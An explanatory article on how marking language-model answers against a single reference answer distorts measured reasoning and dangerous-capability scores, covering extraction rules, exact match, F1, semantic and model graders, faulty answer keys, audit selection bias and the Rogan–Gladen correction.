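# Scoring language models against a single reference answer: effects on measured reasoning, dangerous capabilities and uplift

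## How a model's answer is marked against a reference

Developers and outside researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and report the share each model answers correctly. Reading every response by hand is slow and expensive when a benchmark has thousands of questions and dozens of models take it, so many evaluators write an answer to each question in advance and compare the responses with it. This prepared answer is called the reference answer, gold answer or key, and single-reference scoring means marking a response by its match with one such answer. The resulting percentages appear in research papers, public rankings of models, and the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. In safety reports, a low score may serve as evidence that a model could not help anyone do serious harm.

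### From question to mark

First, an expert writes a question and its reference answer, and ideally a second expert checks both. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They want evaluators to state who wrote the reference answers, whether anyone reviewed them independently, and what happened to questions on which the reviewers could not agree on one answer.

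Some benchmark builders also test draft questions on existing models and keep only those that the models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, used this filter, and its instructions warned reviewers that the automatic matching sometimes marked right answers wrong. Such a filter cannot distinguish a question with a faulty answer key from a difficult one.

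Next the model responds, usually with several sentences or several pages, and the evaluator has to find the final answer in them. A short program often does this by searching for a set phrase or for the last number in the text. The choice of search rule can greatly affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of replies from the open model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school arithmetic problems and ran three extraction rules over the same text. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, taking only a number that followed a prescribed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

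The program then compares the extracted answer with the reference. Extraction and comparison can fail separately. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compares rule-based marking of 36 models with labels from a large model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open mathematics problems, the rules understated Llama-3 70B's score by 30.4 percentage points, 29.0 of which came from failures to find the answer. On questions about a given passage, they understated Gemma-3 27B's score by 28.7 points because the program found nearly every answer but failed to recognise many correct answers as matches.

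*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes marking as a function of the question, the reference and the response. If the expert who wrote the reference knew of a second good answer but left it out, a mechanical rule cannot take that answer into account.

### Four ways of comparing

The running example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a harmless teaching-laboratory technique that copies a chosen stretch of DNA. In each cycle, a machine heats the sample to separate the two strands, then cools it to the annealing temperature, at which short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the strands. An enzyme then builds new strands starting from the primers. Suppose the question is: "A routine PCR yields no product. What is the most likely cause?" The reference answer is "The annealing temperature was too high." One model answers: "A degraded enzyme was to blame."

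Both explanations are plausible. Primers do not attach if the annealing step is too hot, and a degraded enzyme builds no DNA. Given only the information in the question, many competent biologists would accept either explanation and want to check both.

**Exact match** gives credit only if the response is identical to a listed answer. Evaluators usually relax this a little, but the enzyme response still scores zero. The rules of *SQuAD* (2016), an influential set of reading questions on Wikipedia articles, ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Even so, humans scored only 77.0% on the test set when one person's answer to each question was marked against other people's answers, mostly because people included or left out inessential words.

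**Token overlap**, or F1, gives partial credit for shared words. (A token is a unit of text, here roughly a word.) If the reference has *r* tokens, the response has *c*, and they have *m* in common, then

F1 = 2*m* / (*r* + *c*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. Without articles, the reference has five words ("annealing temperature was too high") and so does the enzyme response ("degraded enzyme was to blame"). They share only "was", so F1 is 2/10, or 0.2. If the key lists several answers, the evaluator computes F1 for each and keeps the highest. With "a degraded enzyme" as a second listed answer, the response would get an F1 of 4/7, about 0.57, but would still get zero on exact match.

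The 0.2 comes from incidental grammar and has nothing to do with biology. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from computer science in which the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the response was "P is not equal to NP". The response makes a different claim and is wrong, but it scored 0.84.

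**Semantic matching** compares meaning instead of counting words. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of pairs of answers and trained a small neural network, BEM, to predict them. A response passes if it conveys at least the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. This standard is deliberately asymmetric, so a fuller answer can pass where a less complete one fails. The raters judged 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent, which gives some idea of how many acceptable answers exact matching rejects. But even a perfect semantic matcher should reject the enzyme response, because the matcher judges only equivalence in meaning, and "a degraded enzyme" does not mean "the annealing temperature was too high".

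**A model grader** is a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the response and returns a verdict. That verdict depends heavily on the grader's instructions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, counts a response as correct if it fully contains the reference without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, and "not attempted" if it does neither. The enzyme response is arguably either incorrect or "not attempted", since an overheated annealing step and a dead enzyme can occur together, but it earns no credit in either case. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave their grader a looser instruction. Their sample question is about the former name of Beijing. The reference is "Peking"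 and the response is "Jicheng", which is also a former name but is absent from the key. The prompt ends by asking whether the candidate is correct. A grader with this prompt may draw on its own knowledge and accept an answer that the key lacks. It might accept the enzyme response too, though this example doesn't show whether graders do so dependably.

The table shows how the methods score the enzyme response and two others. The F1 values are calculated from the formula, and the last two columns show the verdict a matcher or grader would give if it made no mistakes.

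| Response | Exact match | F1 | Semantic matching | Model grader told to match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A degraded enzyme was to blame." | 0 | 0.20 | no match | no credit |
| "Annealing was too hot." | 0 | 0.67 | match | correct |
| "The annealing temperature was too low." | 0 | 0.80 | no match | incorrect |

The last response has the highest F1 of the three, even though it gets the direction of the error backwards (too cool an annealing step tends to give unwanted extra products). Semantic matching and a good grader avoid this mistake, and they also credit the paraphrase in the second row. None of the four methods credits the enzyme answer as long as the method's task is to find the reference in the response.

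A model's score can depend heavily on the marking method. Kamalloo and colleagues applied all of these methods to the same answers, which InstructGPT gave to 301 general-knowledge questions without being shown examples. It scored 12.6% by exact match, 27.5% by F1, 63.5% by BEM and 77.1% when it graded its own answers. The researchers also graded the answers themselves and put the score at 71.4%.

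### Agreement, correctness and reasoning

A score from any of these procedures measures agreement with the reference, but readers mostly take it as a measure of whether the answers were correct or how well the model reasoned.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correctness from agreement with a reference. A response is correct if it belongs to the question's set of correct answers, and it agrees with the reference if it is equivalent to the one member of that set the expert wrote down. Paraphrases aside, the two coincide if the set has a single member. To test matching fairly, the researchers therefore took two well-known multiple-choice benchmarks, removed the options, and kept only questions that had a unique answer and were specific enough to answer without the options. This removed more than half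 of the questions. The researchers say that their favourable results for matching do not extend to questions with several correct answers.

Multiple choice is the older way of forcing a single answer. If the options for the PCR question include the annealing temperature and leave out the enzyme, the difficulty disappears, but the model no longer has to think of a cause for itself, which was part of what the question tested. The options may also contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the right option on the benchmark MMLU-Pro without seeing the question, and it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, although this result does not prove that models exploit such clues when they can see the question.

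A response can reach the correct answer through poor reasoning or miss it despite good reasoning. Imagine a response that names the annealing temperature and explains that the annealing step is hot enough to destroy the DNA. The explanation is false, because the strand-separation step is far hotter and the DNA survives it, but a comparison of final answers gives the response full marks. Another response scores nothing because it suspects the enzyme, even though it proposes what a good technician would do next, which is to run a control reaction with DNA and primers known to work. If the control also fails, the fault probably lies in something the two reactions share, such as the enzyme. If it succeeds, the primers and the annealing temperature should be checked.

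German examination law treats correctness and reasoning separately. As Nagl (2026) explains in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, it forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, but allows them to give fewer points to a defensible solution with weak arguments. Nagl adds that a marking scheme that gives credit for results without reasoning penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing. Some evaluators of language models now also assess correctness and reasoning separately. The review form in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) has one field for whether the chosen option is correct, another for whether the justification is correct, and a third for reporting a suspected error in the reference.

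### Where one reference is enough

Some questions really have one answer. If a PCR starts from one double-stranded DNA molecule and doubles the number perfectly in each of 30 cycles, it ends with 2³⁰ molecules, about 1.07 billion. Responses may differ in notation and rounding, and the key can allow for that. The grading instructions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) attach a permitted range to numerical references, so that in one example "119k" passes and "113k" fails. Mechanical rules cope tolerably with such material. Yan and colleagues tested a common rule-based checker on responses that people had already judged, and it gave the right verdict on 83.6% of those with numerical answers. For free text the figure was 8.6%. (Half of the test responses were wrong, so a rule that rejected everything would have reached 50%; the figure presumably counts answers the program could not read as errors.)

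Diagnosis is different because the same symptom can have several causes, and the number of acceptable answers depends on which causes the question rules out. If the PCR question had mentioned that a second reaction with the same tube of enzyme worked that morning, the enzyme response would be a poor answer, and marking against a single reference would be much safer. Writers of diagnostic questions often leave out such facts, perhaps because the intended answer seems obvious to someone who already has it in mind.

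A design task may have a practically unlimited number of good answers. Many primer pairs will copy a given stretch of DNA, for example, so comparing the model's pair with the expert's shows only whether the two match. The sensible test is whether the model's pair works. Chandak and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the task is to draw any network that contains a loop. Checking the answer for a loop is easy, whereas deciding whether it is the same network as the reference can be very hard and is unnecessary for marking it.

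Plans are more complicated to mark because they consist of many steps. A sample grading prompt in McCaslin and colleagues awards a point for each step of a laboratory protocol that has the same content as the most similar step in the "gold standard", even if the wording differs. A sound protocol that reaches the goal by a different method would lose points at every step that departs from the gold standard.

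### Dangerous capabilities and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm, such as giving the kind of laboratory advice that someone would need to make a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks of the sort described above, with questions, keys and graders. An uplift study measures how much using a model improves people's performance, compared with using other resources such as internet search. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers often measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. Graders must also mark the participants' work, often against a prepared answer.

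If marking takes the same fraction off every model's score, the models' order on a leaderboard doesn't change. Unequal errors can change the order, and a developer may lose sales or standing. A safety evaluator instead compares the score with a fixed threshold, and concludes that a model scoring below it lacks the capability of concern. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a laboratory troubleshooting test on which a score under 60% would count as strong evidence against expert-level ability. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 66% of the questions on a test with that threshold, and the marking misses one in ten of those answers while crediting no bad ones. The reported score is 59.4%, so the evaluator rules out an ability that the model has. An overestimate can lead to further testing and unnecessary safeguards, but a developer who investigates the false alarm may discover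 the mistake. After a false reassurance there may be no further test, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then copy), it cannot take them back.

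## Why acceptable answers are marked wrong

An answer is acceptable if qualified experts would accept it for the question as asked. Scoring methods mark some acceptable answers wrong for one of four reasons. The response may give the reference answer in different words or notation. It may give a different answer that is just as good. The question may omit a fact and so allow several readings, each with its own answer. Or the reference may be wrong. Recognising more ways of expressing the reference answer fixes only the errors caused by wording or notation. To credit valid alternatives, evaluators need more references or a way to judge answers on their merits. They have to rewrite or drop ambiguous questions. If a reference is wrong, they have to correct it and mark the responses again.

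### The same answer in other words or notation

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow, such as which vaccines the government funds and which services a doctor may bill together. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the governing rule. If only the unaided answer was wrong, the error counted as a failure of recall. If both answers were wrong, it counted as a failure of reasoning, since the model had been given the rule and apparently could not apply it. A program marked the answers and gave credit only if every part of the response matched the key exactly.

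In early September, when the benchmark covered 25 models, 168 of 3,042 cases fell into the reasoning class, where a case is one model's two attempts at one question. Epstein checked the questions behind most of these cases by hand and found that models had often given the right answer in a different form. One key read "entire_limb" and the models wrote "the entire limb". Another had a hyphen in "2-6" where the models put a dash. A model that writes its answer differently from the key will tend to do so on both attempts, with or without the rule, so the mismatch is likely to be classed as poor reasoning.

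Eleven questions had free-text keys of this kind. Epstein replaced the free text with fixed lists of options, changing nine of the questions in a single revision, and reran every model on them. Reasoning failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16, which reduced the total from 168 to 77.

The revision changed the task as well as the marking, so we can't conclude that 91 of the 107 failures were marking errors. Recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, and a random guess now had a 1.3% to 25% chance of being correct, compared with none on the free-text fields. On one converted question, the models went from no correct unaided answers to 27 out of 28. Their earlier answers may have been correct but worded differently, or the list may have helped them. Epstein says his data cannot separate the two effects.

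A smaller test gives a lower limit on the wording penalty. Epstein ran the old replies through a program that standardizes capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles, and it recovered 25 of the 107 cases. The task and the replies stayed the same, so those 25 must have been marked wrong because of notation alone. Most of the others paraphrased the key, and Epstein notes that only a person can judge paraphrases. No one marked the old replies by hand, so the full size of the penalty is unknown.

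Some of the failures were real. One converted question depends on a rule that applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances", and 13 of the 28 models chose the option that no exception applies, even though they were given the rule. In the October release, reasoning failures make up 2.4% of cases. When one model was run on the whole test twice in July, its results differed on 2.8% of answers, so the remaining failures are too few to support much of a conclusion about reasoning.

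In mathematics a computer can settle many questions of notation. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post about two open Qwen3 models, starts from two scoring programs that differed by about 20 percentage points on the same responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. To trace the difference, the post compares three scorers:

- Scorer A looks for a last line beginning with "Answer:", which the prompt had asked for, and compares the text after it with the reference, character by character, after some tidying.
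- Scorer B does the same, but if it finds no such line it looks for an answer in a box (a typesetting command that draws a frame). The Qwen3 models had learned in training to box their final answers and often left out the line that the prompt requested.
- Scorer C is a software library with its own rules for finding the answer. It uses computer algebra to check whether the answer equals the reference, so that 0.5 matches 1/2 and 2√2 matches √8.

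The table gives the percentage of responses that each scorer marked correct. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Model and problems | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
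| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

For the smaller model on MATH-500, looking in the box added 59.60 points, and moving from scorer B to scorer C added another 18.20. The second gain, which was 22.80 points for the larger model, is the original disagreement of about 20 points. The post attributes all of it to computer algebra, but scorer C also uses different rules to find answers, which may explain part of the gain. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers and leave little room for variant notation, moving from B to C added only 1.25 to 3.33 points. If the new search rules had found many answers that scorer B missed, the AIME scores should have risen further. Most of the gain on MATH-500 therefore probably comes from notation, although fractions and roots may also be harder to find in a response than whole numbers.

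Algebraic matching can accept wrong answers. In one of the post's examples, it accepts x² − 2x + 1 where the reference is (x − 1)². The two are equal, but the expanded form would be wrong if the problem had asked for the factorised form.

The choice of scorer also affects measurements of progress. The post describes the same 8B model after training that made its responses shorter and their notation plainer. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under scorer A but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under scorer C. Part of that fall came from another failure to find answers. The trained model often wrote only the "Answer:" line, which scorer C could not read when the answer was a word or a letter. A second pass over those lines recovered 3.23 points, nearly the whole loss, so the model's mathematical ability had probably changed very little.

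Tidying an answer's formatting or checking it with algebra does not help when the answer is a synonym. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the knowledge of English and Kiswahili used in teaching young children to read. The team had three models grade short answers and told them to ignore capitals, hyphens and spacing but never to accept a synonym. During development, the team noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which the graders rejected as instructed because it was not on the list of accepted answers. Looser instructions or a longer list would have solved the problem, and the team chose a longer list. When a native speaker later edited ten of the Kiswahili questions, most of the edits added accepted answers.

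### A different answer that is equally valid

The evaluator has to know that the degraded enzyme is also a good answer in the PCR example before crediting it. Experts can add it to the answer key if they think of it in time. Otherwise, someone must judge the response without relying on the key or, if the response is a design, test whether it works.

It is hard to say how often good reasoning loses marks in this way. There are clear cases among short factual answers, such as "Jicheng" for "Peking" in the questions that Kamalloo and colleagues re-rated, but there is little evidence for longer solutions. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *RealMath-Eval*. They had experts and four model graders mark 224 solutions that secondary-school pupils had written to 14 examination problems. Each model grader also received a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to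 the steps. The researchers then examined the 64 solutions on which one grader, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the expert by two points or more.

The researchers sorted these 64 disagreements into four categories. None fell into the category for valid methods missing from the rubric. Twenty-six were about how heavily to penalise a slip in calculation, 18 were about skipped steps or unusual layout, and 20 were about gaps in the logic. In the cases they describe in detail, the grader gave too many points. One pupil wrote a fragment of a derivation about a sequence and left the second part of the problem blank. The grader called the fragment an efficient alternative to the reference method and gave it 7 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 1. Instructing a grader to accept other methods may therefore also lead it to give credit for incomplete work.

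The empty category does not prove that valid alternative methods were marked fairly. The researchers reviewed only the solutions on which the grader and the expert disagreed, and both had marked from the same rubric. If a pupil used a valid method that the rubric did not anticipate and both took points off for the missing steps, the case was not reviewed. A second person also re-marked 50 solutions, gave 82% of them the same mark as the first person, and never differed by two points. This shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but both could still have marked down a valid method that the rubric leaves out.

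*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find and repair a fault in a written laboratory protocol. The researchers introduced the fault themselves in 2,000 of the test protocols. Another 259 came from student teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition, and contained the students' own mistakes. Each protocol has one corrected version as its reference, but the researchers acknowledge that equivalent repairs may differ from it in wording or presentation, so they had two model graders judge the meaning. A repair scores 2 if it removes the fault completely and is scientifically consistent with the reference, 1 if it has a minor flaw, and 0 if the fault remains or the repair introduces a serious new one.

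This rule protects paraphrases, but it is less clear whether it protects a different repair. Suppose the faulty protocol lacks a step that stops a reaction before the sample is washed, and the reference restores the reagent that the original protocol used. Another reagent might work equally well. One grader could call that repair consistent with the reference because it serves the same purpose, while another could call it inconsistent because it uses a different substance. Li and colleagues had experts re-score 30% of the responses without seeing the graders' marks, and the average scores differed by less than two points. However, the experts used the same scale, which ties full marks to the reference, and average scores can be close even when scorers disagree about individual responses. It is therefore unknown how often valid repairs that differed from the reference lost marks.

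### A question that allows several readings

One type of fault in the same test can make a question unanswerable. Li and colleagues made protocols ambiguous by replacing an exact instruction with a vague one. In their example, "add 500 µL of PBS" (a common salt solution) became "add an appropriate amount of buffer". The reference answer restores the original instruction. Unless another step in the protocol specifies the volume, a reader cannot know that it was 500 µL, and a competent biologist might name another sensible volume or ask what the experiment required.

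Asking may well be the best response, and the researchers designed their own repair system to leave an ambiguity for a person to clarify if the evidence cannot settle it. On the marking scale, however, a repair that leaves the fault in the protocol scores 0. All ten systems in the comparison had their lowest repair scores on these ambiguous protocols, between 15.0 and 35.3 out of 100. Part of the reason may be that the marking penalises systems for not guessing. It may not explain all of the low scores, because the systems were also worst at recognising this type of fault, which they could do without knowing the missing volume.

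Better matching would not help here because the responses differ in substance. Adding the answer for each reading to the key helps partly, but it gives a model the same credit whether or not it detected the ambiguity. It also fails to credit a conditional response, such as "the enzyme, if the control reaction failed too; otherwise the annealing temperature", unless the key includes that too. It is better to add the missing fact to the question, or to remove the question if nobody can supply that fact. The reviewers who worked with Lelièvre and colleagues rejected 18 of 290 candidate questions, some because they had more than one defensible answer.

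Experts do not have an answer to every question. Epstein included five questions on which the Australian immunisation guideline makes no recommendation, so the correct response is to say that the evidence is insufficient. The models recommended something anyway in 115 of 140 answers. An answer key can cover open questions if its writer knows which ones are open. Epstein counted a sixth question as open when he ran his first models in July, but by September he had decided that the guideline did settle it. All nine models tested before the change had given the recommendation he now accepts.

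### A reference that is itself wrong

Another question in Epstein's test was how long an Aboriginal teenager should have preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The answer in the key, following a 2017 review, was ten years or until age 21. The Australian guideline had changed in 2020 to at least five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule, while eight were marked correct for giving the old one.

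The marking program worked as intended, and a program that compared meanings more accurately would have made the same mistakes. A wrong reference answer also causes wrong answers to be marked correct, which the other causes mostly do not. To guard against outdated reference answers, the benchmark stores a quotation from each question's source, and a program checks that the source still contains it. That check was unlikely to catch this error, because a 2017 article will still contain the same sentence after the guideline changes.

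When Epstein corrected the answer key, every model's score moved by 0.7 points, some up and some down. A change that small can matter near a threshold. Epstein had decided in advance that models "measurably fail" if the whole 95% confidence interval around the leading model's score lies below a threshold, which he later set at 95%. Under the faulty key, the leading model was marked right on 126 of 137 questions, and if the key had also been wrong on one of those, the models would have met the criterion for failure. Under the corrected key, it was marked right on 127, so it would take two such errors.

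Nineteen of the 28 models disagreed with this incorrect key, but all 28 also disagreed with a correct key, on a question about a recent change to a vaccine recommendation. Twenty-five gave the previous rule, and all 28 answered correctly once they had the text of the new one. Widespread disagreement can therefore help an evaluator choose which keys to check first, but only the source can settle whether a key is right. Lelièvre and colleagues take this approach, keeping questions that no model answers correctly and flagging them for an expert.

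### How common are faulty references?

Audits of three well-known benchmarks found high error rates, but the audits selected questions in different ways. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes each of its questions as having a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published research. About 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI, one of the exam's two makers, later ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

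Both figures include problems other than wrong reference answers, since a misleading answer may come from a poor question. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-checked version of the exam by researchers at Alibaba, distinguishes ambiguous questions, incorrect answers, and explanations that do not match their answers. An auditor who reports these separately shows the benchmark's owner which questions to rewrite and which reference answers to correct.

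In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, though some of these errors may not have affected the answer. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 originally.

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark whose reference is a set of automatic tests that a model's program must pass. These tests can be too narrow to accept every working program. For example, if a test expects an error message in exact words that the task never mentioned, a working program with a different message will fail. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that an OpenAI audit published in February 2026 examined 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed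 tests that reject correct solutions.

The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI had picked because models often failed them. It found flawed tests in 82 of these (59.4%), or about 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems may include some with flawed tests too, but nobody can estimate how many from a sample chosen for failure.

Why such a sample exaggerates the problem is easy to work out. Let *p* be the share of questions with a faulty reference, *a* the share of those that models fail, and *b* the share of sound questions that they fail. Among the failed questions, the share with a faulty reference is

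*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's questions have faulty reference answers, and that models fail 90% of those questions and 10% of the rest. Then 32% of the failed questions have faulty references, more than six times the rate in the whole benchmark. If better models still fail 90% of the questions with faulty references but only 2% of the rest, the figure rises to 70% for the same benchmark. An audit of failures will therefore find a higher share of faulty references as models improve.

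The same selection can happen while a benchmark is being built. *Humanity's Last Exam* discarded draft questions that models could answer, and the FutureHouse figure describes the chemistry and biology questions that remained. That figure may not hold for the exam's other subjects, and is even less likely to hold for benchmarks built without this filter. Epoch AI's 42% refers to every problem in FrontierMath, so it needs no correction for the auditor selecting problems that models failed.

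Auditors who examine only failures also miss answers that were wrongly marked correct because the reference was faulty, such as the eight that gave the outdated rule on rheumatic fever. In programming, a model might pass an overly narrow test because it has memorised the original solution, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. To estimate how many references are wrong and how much they lower or raise scores, an auditor needs a random sample that includes answers marked correct.

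## How scoring errors change a measured result

Marking acceptable answers wrong lowers a model's score. Credit for answers that the model guessed or reached by poor reasoning raises it.

### Credit for poor reasoning

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Zhang and Nguyen of Amazon Web Services, tested 21 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was GPQA, with 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the other had 500 exam-style questions about Amazon's cloud services. Each model had to choose an option and explain the choice. The answer score is the usual percentage of correct choices, while the full score counts a question as correct only if the choice is correct and the explanation is sound. A Claude model compared each explanation with the official one three times, and the majority verdict determined whether the explanation counted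 as sound.

| Model | GPQA, answer score | GPQA, full score | Cloud questions, answer score | Cloud questions, full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 83.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.9 | 30.4 | 72.6 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9 | 22.5 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 12.2 |

Counting the explanations lowered scores by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions across all 21 models. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.3 70B tied on GPQA only when explanations were not counted. Mistral 7B's answer score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its correct choices are poor evidence that it could do the science.

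One chemistry question asked how many oxygen atoms the main product of a reaction contains. The product is cyclohexanone, which has one. A model wrongly identified it as methyl cyclopentanone, which also has one, and so chose the right option. In other cases a model calculated a value that was not among the options and picked the nearest.

The drops may overstate how often poor reasoning earned credit. The prompt limited models to four or five sentences, yet on conceptual questions the judge could fail an explanation for not saying why the other options were wrong. The judge also worked from a single official explanation, and Zhang and Nguyen report no check of its verdicts against human experts. Claude Sonnet models had the smallest drops on both sets, which could mean that they reasoned better or that a Claude judge favoured explanations like its own. The judge's verdict counted only when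 the answer was correct, so the full score could not exceed the answer score, and the design could not detect good reasoning that led to a rejected answer.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) marked models' reasoning whether or not their final answers were correct. The test has 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Each problem came in two versions, one with an added passage that looked relevant but was not. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which gave 45,402 scored responses. When the prompt requested an explanation, a model grader separately marked whether the final answer was correct, whether the reasoning followed a path equivalent to the worked solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning shown.

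| Share of responses with | Original problem | Irrelevant passage added |
|---|---|---|
| a correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| an answer that followed from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

On the original problems, the rate of correct answers was 4.3 points higher than the rate of correct reasoning, so at least 7% of the correct answers came without reasoning that the grader accepted. The true share may be higher, because any responses that reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer narrow the gap. Some of these correct answers without accepted reasoning may still have come from good reasoning, because Akimitsu counted a missing explanation as incorrect reasoning. On the original problems, 6.8% of responses had no explanation, which is enough to account for the whole gap. In pilot runs, GPT-5.5 often reasoned at length in a hidden channel and then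 replied with only a word or number.

The bottom row shows the risk of checking only whether an argument is consistent. At least 23.7% of responses to the original problems reached a wrong answer through consistent reasoning, and adding the irrelevant passage raised that minimum to 35.5%. The two graders agreed about the final answer in 97.6% of the responses they both marked, but this does not show that the reasoning marks are reliable.

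The two studies report very different amounts of credit for poor reasoning, probably in part because their question formats differ. A guess is often right when there are four options, but rarely when the answer is a formula or a set of numbers. The Amazon judge also applied a stricter standard to explanations. An evaluator therefore cannot apply either figure to another benchmark.

### The measured score

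Suppose now that only the final answers matter. Let *a* be the true share of acceptable answers. The scoring method marks a share *s* of these as correct, which is its sensitivity. It also marks a share *f* of the unacceptable answers as correct, which is its false-positive rate. The measured score is then

*m* = *s* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*).

The first term is credit for acceptable answers and the second is credit for unacceptable ones. Subtracting the true share from both sides gives the error:

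*m* − *a* = *f* · (1 − *a*) − (1 − *s*) · *a*.

The score is too low only if the credit lost on acceptable answers, (1 − *s*) · *a*, is larger than the credit given to unacceptable ones, *f* · (1 − *a*). If *s* is below 1, that condition is the same as

*a* / (1 − *a*) > *f* / (1 − *s*).

The two errors cancel exactly where *a* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*). Below that point the measured score is too high.

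If a method misses one in five acceptable answers and credits one in twenty unacceptable ones, then *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05. The errors cancel when 20% of the model's answers are acceptable (0.05/0.25).

| True share *a* | Credit for acceptable answers | Credit for unacceptable answers | Measured score *m* | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 12.5% | +2.5 |
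| 20% | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 2.5 | 42.5% | −7.5 |
| 80% | 64.0 | 1.0 | 65.0% | −15.0 |
| 100% | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0% | −20.0 |

This method is four times as likely to reject an acceptable answer as to credit an unacceptable one, but it still overstates a weak model's score. Nearly all of a weak model's answers are unacceptable, so the method wrongly credits more answers than it wrongly rejects. Strict marking therefore doesn't guarantee an underestimate. The earlier example, in which a true 66% was measured as 59.4%, assumed that the marking credited no unacceptable answers (*f* = 0), so errors could only lower the score.

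Lenient marking raises the true accuracy at which the errors cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (*s* = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3). Its errors cancel at 75%, and it overstates the accuracy of every model below that. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%.

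All measured scores lie between *f* and *s*, so measured differences between models are smaller than the real ones. In the table, a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 7.5. A model that answers everything acceptably scores 80%, and someone who did not know *s* might conclude that it fails a fifth of the questions.

### Working back to the true share

Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can undo the distortion. Writing the formula as *m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) · *a* and solving for *a* gives

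*a* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For a measured 42.5%, the formula gives 0.375/0.75, which is the true 50%. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Several recent evaluations of language models use it.

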